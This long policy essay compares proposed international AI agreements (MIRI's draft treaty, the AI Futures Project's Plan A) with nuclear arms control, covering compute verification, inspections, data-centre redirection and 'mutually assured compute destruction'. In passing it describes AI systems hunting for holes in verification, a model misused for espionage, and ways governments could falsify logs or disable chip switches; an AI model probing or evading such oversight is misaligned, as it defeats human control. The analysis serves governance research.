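A bomb-maker cannot replace plutonium with a consumer product, but an AI developer might be able to replace AI chips with the processors in phones, laptops and games consoles. These devices are poor substitutes at present because they have too little memory and the links between them are slow, so a thousand of them do much less than their combined speed suggests. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread over distant machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips.

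According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He can just about imagine the Chinese government trying this, but not doing it in secret.

The margin depends on how many devices there are. Under the plan, governments should act when consumer hardware production doubles, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. An economic boom driven by AI could bring that date forward. The proposed remedies are a tradable cap on ordinary processors or a redesign that makes them useless for training AI. Either would extend controls from a few dozen companies to one of the world's largest consumer industries, although Alexander stresses that no one would need a licence to own a laptop.

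Scher and colleagues are more worried about the same problem. If training methods keep improving at their historical pace, they write, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research as well as chips. Similarly, Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that once a university's equipment is enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, which would make an agreement between governments that do not trust each other impossible.

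Plutonium does not go out of date in this way. Eighty years of weapons research have reduced the amount needed for a bomb by perhaps a few kilograms from the 6 kg used at Nagasaki, and a country still needs a reactor to make its own.

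## The economic value of civilian AI and the incentive to keep or break restraint

A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, and most countries with power reactors have never built a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968, depends on that separation. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

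Such a bargain would be harder to strike over frontier AI, because it would forbid developing the stronger general-purpose systems that AI companies' customers and investors are paying for.

### The peaceful-use bargain

The nuclear bargain has helped some states move closer to a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the treaty's leeway for peaceful uses may extend to national enrichment and reprocessing plants. A state can therefore get close to a weapon without breaking the rules. Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, also helped countries acquire the means to make bomb fuel. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

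Nuclear inspectors can watch a physical boundary between civilian and weapons use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, far below the 90% typical of weapons, and a utility that wants to sell more electricity gains nothing by enriching to that level. AI has no such boundary, because a model that gets better at writing software for a bank also gets better at finding flaws in software that an intelligence agency would like to break into.

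Robichaud adds that separating military from peaceful uses would not solve the main problem, because safety researchers worry just as much about a powerful civilian system that does not do what its makers intend. An AI agreement therefore has to limit a civilian product directly, which the 1968 treaty did not do.

### Two industries of very different size

AI Frontiers puts nuclear power at less than 10% of the world's energy, but that figure is closer to its share of electricity, which is about 9%. Its share of all energy is smaller. Reactors generate roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, worth about $190 billion at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

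Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion of it between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. The planned total is nearly four times the estimated value of all the world's nuclear electricity. This comparison is rough, because it sets one industry's investment against another's sales, and some of the money goes on things like Amazon's warehouses rather than AI.

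AI revenue is smaller but growing fast. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). By the estimate above, Anthropic now earns about a sixth as much as all the world's reactors combined.

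Investors have started to doubt that this spending will pay off. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash in the third quarter than their businesses generated, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. These doubts could help or hurt an agreement. Companies that are losing money in a race might welcome a rule that slowed everyone down, but companies that have borrowed heavily to expand would fear anything that reduced future sales.

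### What restraint would take away

"The cost of stopping AI" can mean giving up existing systems, giving up further growth in their use, or giving up only stronger systems. The MIRI draft and Plan A differ most in how they treat stronger systems.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing systems | Continues | Continues, even during the opening halt |
| Growth in use | Allowed, with chips under monitoring | Allowed, with limits on the pace |
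| Stronger general-purpose systems | Forgone, possibly for decades | Delayed, then allowed up to a shared ceiling |
| Specialised systems such as self-driving cars | Allowed | Allowed, under general limits on compute |

Wider use of AI could be worth a great deal even if the models stopped improving. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview, Kokotajlo argues that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the economy over twenty years, as businesses learned to use it. Anthropic's growth is consistent with this. According to Financial Express, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with the company rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. But the models also improved a lot during those months, so the figures don't show how many of these customers would have spent that much on the older ones.

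The cost of giving up stronger systems is even less certain. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace workers completely. Agent World's economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. The median difference in growth is only 2.6 points, which, if steady, would make Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large after twenty years. The 3.6 figure therefore probably depends heavily on the simulations with the fastest growth.

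RAND calls the result an upper bound because Agent World assumes that developers have made autonomous AI safe and deployed it successfully. MIRI disputes that assumption. Someone who thinks that superintelligence built on the current path would probably kill everyone won't count the extra growth as a cost of restraint, because nobody would be alive to benefit from it. Much of the disagreement about what restraint costs is about how dangerous the forbidden systems are.

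Under the MIRI draft, the economic cost would grow each year as the gap widened between what AI can do and what people believe it could have done. Plan A mostly imposes a delay. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes AI systems in the mid-2030s that can do most white-collar jobs and bring double-digit or even triple-digit annual growth. Governments pay citizens a dividend, which Buteau, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, says they fund by auctioning automation permits. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The growth figures come from a scenario and may be wildly optimistic, but a government that expected even half that growth would find Plan A much easier to tolerate than a freeze.

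Even if Plan A is cheaper for the public, the leading companies might not agree, because they would have to publish their algorithms and would lose their main advantage as rivals caught up. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes the AI Futures Project as expecting "strong opposition" from them.

Anthropic shows what such a firm has at stake. Some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. That is about 46 times its annualised revenue for the first half of the year, so they are mostly paying for future growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also reads its core plan as using AI to build better AI, which the MIRI draft would forbid. Anthropic could still use its data centres to serve customers,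 but it might struggle to pay for them all if its models stopped improving.

### Pressure to loosen the agreement or leave it

AI companies would have good reason to fight restraint both before and after it began. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that they gain commercially by resisting transparency rules, limits on capability and verification. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. That total covers far more than AI, but it is less than 0.03% of what the four large American companies plan to invest in 2026, so they could spend many times as much on lobbying with little effect on their budgets.

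Governments also lobby for their own companies. Chatham House reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, lobbied successfully to weaken the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The reactor industry has lobbied hard too, but nothing a utility sells requires a nuclear weapons programme.

Most of this pressure would probably be open and legal. A company could ask for a higher training limit, a broader exemption for specialised systems or a narrower definition of forbidden research. Buteau asks whether "AI research" under Plan A would include ordinary software, mathematics, robotics and chip design. Each has an industry behind it, and regulators would have to resist pressure from these industries for years. Exemptions could greatly weaken an agreement before anyone broke it.

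The armed forces would also benefit from the permitted systems. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative American think tank, and the physicist Michael Hochberg give two examples. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. In April 2026 Anthropic said that another of its models, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic, a commercial company, trained both models to be generally capable.

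Either agreement would allow a government to fund civilian AI for its military value and build data centres that it might later redirect to military use. But a party that already has useful military AI has less to gain from a small secret improvement. How much this reduces the temptation to cheat depends on whether the next systems would be slightly better or would change the balance of power.

The most serious pressure to break restraint may come from governments that fear losing an industrial competition. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution, when some countries pulled far ahead of others. Alexander shows how one country could pull ahead even under an agreement. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about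 ninefold in ten years. In Plan A, the parties therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that they all monitor. Nuclear disarmament never needed controls on the whole economy, because uranium enrichment has never been a major source of national wealth.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think this makes a treaty hopeless. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as weapons that inspectors can count and cap. In their view, the real contest is between industrial bases, over computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no change in any inventory. They add that China would cheat while the United States obeyed, and they want Washington to deny China and its partners the inputs instead. (They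 disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing the "category error" argument, with their editing.)

Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting models would achieve little, but the MIRI draft relies on limiting training and tracking chips, which are among the inputs they say matter. They also claim that none of these inputs can be inspected or capped, yet they recommend strict export controls on chips, including those already in circulation. Such controls would require officials to find out where the chips are and who uses them. It is hard to see why this would be feasible for one government acting against China but impossible for two governments that had agreed to cooperate.

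Their political objection is stronger. They argue that states which regard AI as essential to their power will not accept real limits on it, whatever means of verification are available. Their evidence is mostly historical, from Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. These cases show that determined states cheat when others won't enforce the rules, but not whether fear of superintelligence could make a limit serve both countries' interests.

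China might like an AI arms control agreement much more than the inspections that would make one credible. Dodge and Hochberg say that Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and wants to slow others down, while Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes.

### Secret models are hard to sell

Commercial value gives a company much less reason to cheat in secret than to campaign publicly against the restrictions. A company that trained an illegal model would need customers to earn money from it, and those customers would notice if it could do things that no legal model could. Competitors would notice too, and would have a strong reason to report it. A state with a secret plutonium store does not run this risk of exposure, because it does not need to sell the plutonium.

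A company could still profit from a secret model by using it to trade shares or design drugs and selling only the results. Investigators might take a long time to tell an illegal model's work from a talented team's. But the gain would have to justify the risk of losing the rest of the business, which for a large AI company means thousands of customers and, in Anthropic's case, a valuation in the trillions.

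Companies also leave records that governments can use. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October to sell shares to the public, it had to describe its finances and main risks, including the danger that its growing use of AI in its own research could make its models improve faster than its safety work. Electricity suppliers, lenders and landlords keep their own records of the same business, so a company planning a large secret training run would have to deceive many of them at once.

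The weapons laboratories that made the world's plutonium had no shareholders, and few of their outside suppliers knew what the laboratories were doing. In this respect, commercial AI should be easier to police than a nuclear weapons programme, as long as any cheating is done by a company acting on its own behalf.

### Auditors inside AI companies

Choussat and Khoja take this idea much further in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could question employees. They could also read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and chip-use records.

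Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that companies routinely log their experiments. Inspectors could use AI to search these records, find the jobs that used the most computing power and ask what they were for. They could then enforce fairly detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI systems may work on AI research without supervision, or on the skills that developers may train into a finished model. One weakness of Plan A is that inspectors must judge what a training run is likely to produce. The proposal would help with this because the code and experimental results would give inspectors much more evidence than the sight of a busy data centre.

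One objection to inspections is that the inspectors would learn every trade secret. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of these secrets by bribing employees, hacking networks or tampering with hardware. They are probably right that AI companies are poorly protected against a determined government. But inspectors would get nearly all of the secrets legally, whereas spying yields only some of them and carries risk. Companies that resist much milder rules would resist this too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has agreed to embedded evaluators, but inspectors who answer to the Chinese government would be much harder to accept.

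How well the proposal works depends on who is cheating. It looks strong against a company that wants to exceed the limits for profit. The company would have to keep false records good enough to fool the inspectors while its engineers worked from true ones, and any of those engineers might expose the deception. Supporters of whole-lab inspection rely on reasoning and analogy because nobody has tested it, but their reasoning is good.

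Inspectors would also have some chance of catching a government that took resources from an audited company. They could notice missing chips, unexplained computing jobs or a team of senior researchers who had all resigned in the same month. But these signs would not show where the resources had gone, as with the chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed. A government could also order the company to help deceive inspectors, and could threaten employees who considered speaking to foreigners.

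Whole-lab inspection would miss a state project that had never been part of an audited company. A government could staff it from military institutes and run it on chips it had diverted before the agreement, so inspectors could read every message in every Chinese and American AI company and find no mention of it. Choussat and Khoja recognise this gap and propose to close it with chip producers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data.

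These are largely the methods behind Plan A's chip count, so they leave the same margin of error. Company audits would improve the count by showing how many chips each company had, but they could not reveal where the remaining chips were. Audits might even help a secret project, because inspectors would learn the other country's best AI methods and their government could pass these to its own secret researchers. If Choussat and Khoja are right that spies would obtain the methods anyway, audits add little to this danger. But in that case a secret project would mainly lack chips, so any error in the chip count would be more serious.

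American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. They visited declared bases, and both countries kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference. An agreement to prevent superintelligence might have much less room for error.

### Benefits that a cheat could lose

The civilian value of AI can also give states a reason to stay in an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Plan A, countries other than the United States and China could host data centres, have access to the AI systems and receive a share of the wealth those systems create. A country caught cheating could lose all of these benefits.

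The nuclear record only modestly supports this idea. Robichaud explains the small number of nuclear-armed states by security guarantees, export controls and inspections, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a norm against acquiring the bomb. He does not list access to nuclear power, which may have made the treaty more attractive to sign but did not stop Iraq or North Korea from cheating.

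AI benefits could be easier to withdraw than nuclear ones. A supplier that has built a reactor abroad cannot take it back, though it can stop sending fuel. If a country uses an AI model through a data centre abroad, the supplier can cut off access in minutes. Sharing access to models is therefore less risky than sharing chips, and sharing chips could turn into another Atoms for Peace. Plan A's offer of data centres on members' own territory is more generous but also riskier, because the data centres would be harder to withdraw.

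None of this would matter much to the United States or China, which have their own models and would be providing the benefits. They could threaten each other only with a loss of trade. China would lose any licensed access to Nvidia's chips that an agreement had given it, and the United States would lose Chinese goods that its data centres need. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists rare earths, transformers and power plants among the products in which China leads.

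The threat of cutting off China's chips would be strong at first, since chips need replacing after several years and Huawei's are much weaker. But Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of such technology has a half-life of five to ten years. A halt under the MIRI draft might have to last for decades, long after China could replace the chips it would lose by cheating.

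## Redirecting commercial data centres if an agreement collapses

If an AI agreement collapsed, the data centres that had served customers while it was in force would still have their power supplies, cooling and staff, so neither government would have to build anything before it started training again. These sites are the largest part of AI's mobilisation base, and customers would have paid for them.

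AI companies can use the same chips to serve customers, develop stronger models and do safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between rival countries, assumes that a frontier company racing at full speed gives 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to stronger models and 5% to safety.

In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also guesses that about half of AI companies' compute goes to research and training. As a first domestic step, he would require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research, which he thinks might slow progress by 25 to 50%. Officials could enforce this split without knowing much about what each data centre was doing. But if the rule lapsed, a company could immediately increase its research compute fivefold by ceasing to serve customers.

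### What redirecting a data centre takes

Training a large model requires more communication between chips than running one. To answer a customer, a company needs only enough linked chips to hold one copy of the model, and thousands of copies can run side by side without exchanging data. In a training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly send each other corrections to it. To redirect a site to training, a company would have to move customers off it, load the training software and data, and make sure the links between chips were fast enough. A site built for both purposes would already have fast links, but at one built only to run models, engineers might first have to install new cables and switches.

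Some dangerous work would not even require rewiring the data centre. If AI systems can do AI research, running them as researchers is inference, the same service that customers buy. A company could put a million copies of a programming assistant to work on its own research.

A power reactor is much further from a bomb, because its fresh fuel needs more enrichment and its spent fuel needs reprocessing. Operators also have to shut down most types of reactor to remove the fuel. For planning purposes, the IAEA estimates that turning spent fuel into bomb components would take one to three months, and that turning low-enriched uranium into them would take three to twelve. Both estimates are for a state that already has the necessary plants, which most countries with power reactors lack.

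A data centre is more like an enrichment plant than a reactor. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly 70% of the work needed to make it weapon-grade. This is why negotiators worry much more about enrichment than about reactors. Nearly every large commercial data centre is dual-use in the same way.

### Checks on workloads and limits on chips

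An agreement could make redirection slower or easier to notice. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways to do this and think that limits on networking are especially promising. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside, enough to carry text to customers but too slow for the corrections that chips exchange during training. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not need to see any code.

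Even under the networking limit, a group of 128 H100 chips could by itself exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about six months. A run a hundred times as large would take the same group about fifty years, so the networking limit would work well against the runs that matter most. It would do little to stop AI systems from working as researchers, because it is designed to allow inference.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to account for how chips are used. The data centre keeps a register of its computing jobs, inspectors re-run a sample to check that the results match, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to re-run the jobs in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inferring a chip's work from its power use is less intrusive, but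 they expect that a determined government could fool that method.

Their strongest lock is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips, though most of the methods they survey need years of development.

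*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. It finds that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, new verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which uses network taps to check the work of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. An agreement would need such checks to work across sites with 100,000 chips or more, against a government trying to defeat them.

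Checks on workloads stop working once a government expels the inspectors, and only physical limits on the hardware would then slow the government down. If those limits were in the cabling, a government with spare parts in storage could probably remove them in weeks. Limits built into the chips would last longer, but the government would have the chips and could keep trying to break the limits for as long as its rival allowed. Reactor fuel, by contrast, needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon, whether or not inspectors are present.

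### The dry-tinder objection

Plan A lets the stock of data centres grow enormously while holding back the software that runs on them. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, argued in July 2026 that this could make the world more dangerous than having no deal. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings to study the fire from.

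His argument concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better systems improve it faster, and progress runs away. It has four steps:

1. Around 2030, the United States and China pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion would begin.
2. Compute keeps growing, to about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040.
3. The deal fails, and someone redirects all this compute to AI research.
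4. The explosion that the deal postponed now happens much faster.

Davidson takes the growth figures from the AI Futures Project's supplement, along with its estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion is 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. By 2040, compute has grown 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, and the explosion is about 600 times as fast.

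These results depend heavily on how much additional compute speeds up research. Gan assumes a weaker relationship, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal fails | Compute relative to 2030 | Length at Davidson's rate | Length at the square-root rate |
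|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | One year | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | Two weeks | Five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day | Less than four days |

Even at the slower rate, a government would have days or weeks, rather than a year, to understand what was happening. Kokotajlo accepts the basic point and says that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, even without counting any progress in between.

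Davidson adds that a software overhang would also build up. An international consortium would decide which of the companies' published methods were too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the deal could immediately start using all the banned ones. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, so there would be more potential cheaters to monitor, and each would have reason to fear that another was about to cheat.

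### What the objection depends on

The most dramatic figures assume that compute is the main constraint on research, and this is their weakest assumption. A week-long experiment still takes a week with ten thousand times as many chips, and researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. AI systems could find ways around many of these delays, but to fit a year's progress into a day they would have to avoid nearly all of them at once. The 600-fold speed-up should therefore be treated as an upper limit. The 25-fold figure for 2033 is still worrying, and it depends on much weaker assumptions.

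The objection also depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson says that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, Plan A could create a new danger by supplying the missing compute.

A third condition is that the time gained does not improve safety enough to offset the faster race that follows. A race that starts in 2035 after several years of successful safety research could be less dangerous than one that starts in 2030, even if it moves faster. Davidson acknowledges this possibility and calls himself sympathetic to Plan A overall. The deal must also fail with the new data centres intact, which is the outcome the AI Futures Project most wants to prevent.

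### A model of pauses under growing compute

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out one case in which a pause lowers risk even though compute accumulates. The paper follows a single AI developer from the point where AI automates software engineering to the point where AI beats the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan presents the results as illustrations of a scenario.

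In the model, danger has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, so it accumulates with every month spent at that level. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how far capability rises.

Now suppose that the developer stops for twelve months while compute doubles every six, and that nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. The developer resumes with four times the compute and climbs faster. The total step hazard is unchanged, because the developer climbs the same distance. The pause therefore changes total hazard by

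ΔH = (months paused × monthly state hazard of the paused system) − state hazard saved by climbing faster afterwards.

For a pause at the start, waiting adds 0.028 to total hazard and the faster climb removes 0.201, so total hazard falls by 0.173. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is total hazard, so it falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. If the pause starts later, the reduction from the faster climb hardly changes, but the increase from waiting grows because the developer is then holding a more dangerous system. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8 of the 18, and any later pause raises the risk.

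Gan's result shows that an overhang is not harmful in every case, since the early pause still helps even though compute piles up during it. But it leaves Davidson's case open, because it relies on step hazard per month being proportional to speed. A developer who goes twice as fast then faces twice the monthly danger for half as many months, so the total is the same. If the monthly danger instead rose with the square of speed, going twice as fast would double the total. Davidson fears that people will lose control because events move too fast for them to react, which means that danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Gan says that in that case faster catch-up after a pause could add risk, and calls this "the overhang worry".

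Compute also grows less in Gan's model, where it quadruples during the pause, while Davidson has it growing a hundredfold or more. In Gan's model there is no rival, and the developer obeys the rules.

How the developer uses the pause matters far more than when compute grows. In another of Gan's calculations, the developer moves its research compute to safety work for the first twelve months, then resumes at the original pace, and the risk falls from 75% to 15%. Because compute has quadrupled, that pace now takes only an eighth of the total instead of half. This is a good argument for an orderly end to a pause, but it depends on safety research being about as productive as the scenario assumes, which nobody has measured. Two countries racing after a failed deal would also be unlikely to leave most of their chips for other work.

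### Destroying the new data centres

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address the dry-tinder problem. If the deal breaks down, each power destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, so that a new race starts with roughly the compute both had before it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed using sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance without any such agreement.

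Kokotajlo describes two ways for the United States and China to be able to disable each other's data centres, and recommends using both. In the first, American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States, so either country could shut down the other's chips by ceasing to send the code. Someone might hack this system or build in a way around it, so the second method is deliberately crude. The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal failed, each power could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before they could be captured, and thinks this would carry far less risk of a world war than China firing missiles at northern Virginia.

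Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons.

The first problem is that detection might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. Even if it was only half finished, the cheat could copy its new models and methods elsewhere before losing the data centres. The cheat might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for holes in the verification, so Kokotajlo suggests that all AI systems should refuse such work. He also relies on research data centres publishing their logs in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm without waiting for a monthly inspection. That should work well against a company hiding something in an honest system of logs, but less well against a government that has falsified the logs.

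Davidson's second doubt is whether the destruction would succeed, since a cheat could secretly disable the switches and fly in troops to defend its sites. He proposes banning each power's forces from anywhere near its own foreign data centres. A third AI power would add another difficulty. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's sites and China only the others, neither could stop a European breakout alone, and the United States would have to trust China to do its share.

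He worries most that the injured party would not retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches missiles expects missiles in return, so both sides hold back. Two countries that could destroy each other's data centres would have the same reason to hold back, but the plan needs the injured party to strike. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its own and race.

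Destruction would also leave China further behind. Under Plan A, each country keeps some chips in storage, in proportion to its share of compute before the deal. Davidson estimates that destroying all other chips in 2040 would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent a quick rebuild, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and lose its own. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully to loosen controls on selling its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy would be far greater.

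Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destroying data centres would be huge and says that it should be. If destruction were cheap, governments might threaten it over a tariff. He wants them to use it only as a last resort, to stop something worse, and to rely on ordinary diplomacy for everything else. He concedes that they might not use it. In his example, a new American president is keen on AI, safety research has gone fairly well, and American companies start an intelligence explosion that they believe is safe. Other governments have doubts but are "too chicken" to destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had years to study the danger and rivals would have judged it tolerable.

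That may be true, but it supports Plan A as a whole more than the destruction. In the example, nobody restores the earlier balance of compute, and the explosion goes ahead with all the new data centres. If the companies were wrong about safety, this is the fast and dangerous outcome that Davidson describes.

### False alarms and the temptation to strike first

Inspectors will sometimes wrongly suspect a data centre. If they checked 10,000 computing jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 (both numbers are assumptions), they would have about one false alarm a day. A phone call would resolve most of them, but some would come during a crisis, and seizing a site in Mongolia by mistake could start the war that the plan is meant to avoid. A mistake with the rival-held switch would do less harm, since the chips could presumably restart once the codes resumed. But because a shutdown would be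 easy to undo, governments would be more tempted to order one in the lesser disputes that Kokotajlo wants to keep it out of.

To get round a government's reluctance to retaliate, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but false alarms far more dangerous. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. With an automatic system, no officer would be there to make that judgement. An AI agreement could also produce cases that are harder to judge than a missile launch, such as a new training method that one government's experts consider harmless and another's consider reckless. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*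 criticises Plan A for setting up the mutual threat in detail but including almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions.

The switches could also give an advantage to whoever struck first. Davidson expects a careful cheat to be ready to destroy its opponent's data centres as soon as the opponent noticed the breakout. A cheat that disabled the switch on its own chips and then turned off its rival's chips would be far ahead. The unequal stores make this worse for China, because even if both sides lost all their new data centres, the United States would have ten times as much compute left as China. Equal stores would remove that advantage, but would require the United States to give up its current lead.

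Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kyle Corbitt, one of the plan's critics, who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres because Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks good enough economic terms would solve this. Kokotajlo would choose another host, and thinks a country with no AI industry might welcome the bargaining power. But a host could threaten to destroy the data centres itself, so its mistakes and quarrels could also set off a collapse.

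### Limiting compute instead

Davidson would prefer to prevent compute from building up by banning new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If this deal failed, a country would have to build extra data centres before it could use them, which takes much longer than taking existing ones away from customers. Even a loose cap would help. By the AI Futures Project's exchange rate between compute and speed, letting compute grow tenfold before a collapse would make an intelligence explosion five times as fast, compared with about 600 times as fast under Plan A by 2040.

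Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", but he has several objections. He suspects that new kinds of AI cause more safety problems than larger versions of existing ones. Developers can also use spare compute to run safer but less efficient designs. For instance, today's models write much of their reasoning in readable words, but future ones might reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that are efficient but that people can't read. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute, a world that kept building data centres could soon supply it, but under a cap, keeping reasoning readable would slow progress tenfold.

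Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about which kind of progress a government can undo. Kokotajlo points out that governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Davidson replies that nobody will want to destroy chips that have become the basis of the economy. He would start with software progress because compute is easy to add later but very hard to remove. Davidson's argument seems stronger here, since a plan that depends on reversing progress works only if a government is willing to reverse it. But his approach gives up some protection against secret projects, because better software leaks to them, unlike new data centres. He proposes tighter security and software that works only on very large or specially matched hardware, but neither would stop every leak.

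A cap handles false alarms better than mutual destruction does, because neither government has to destroy anything quickly and inspectors can spend weeks investigating a suspicious building site. If existing chips are under reasonable control, there is also less to gain from striking first, since the attacker would not have ten thousand times the old compute available. Governments and companies would find a cap hard to accept, because companies now building data centres at record speed would have to stop, and the economy would lose the growth those data centres would have brought. But it may be harder to persuade a parliament to accept mutual destruction, which requires each country to leave its own data centres open to attack by the other.

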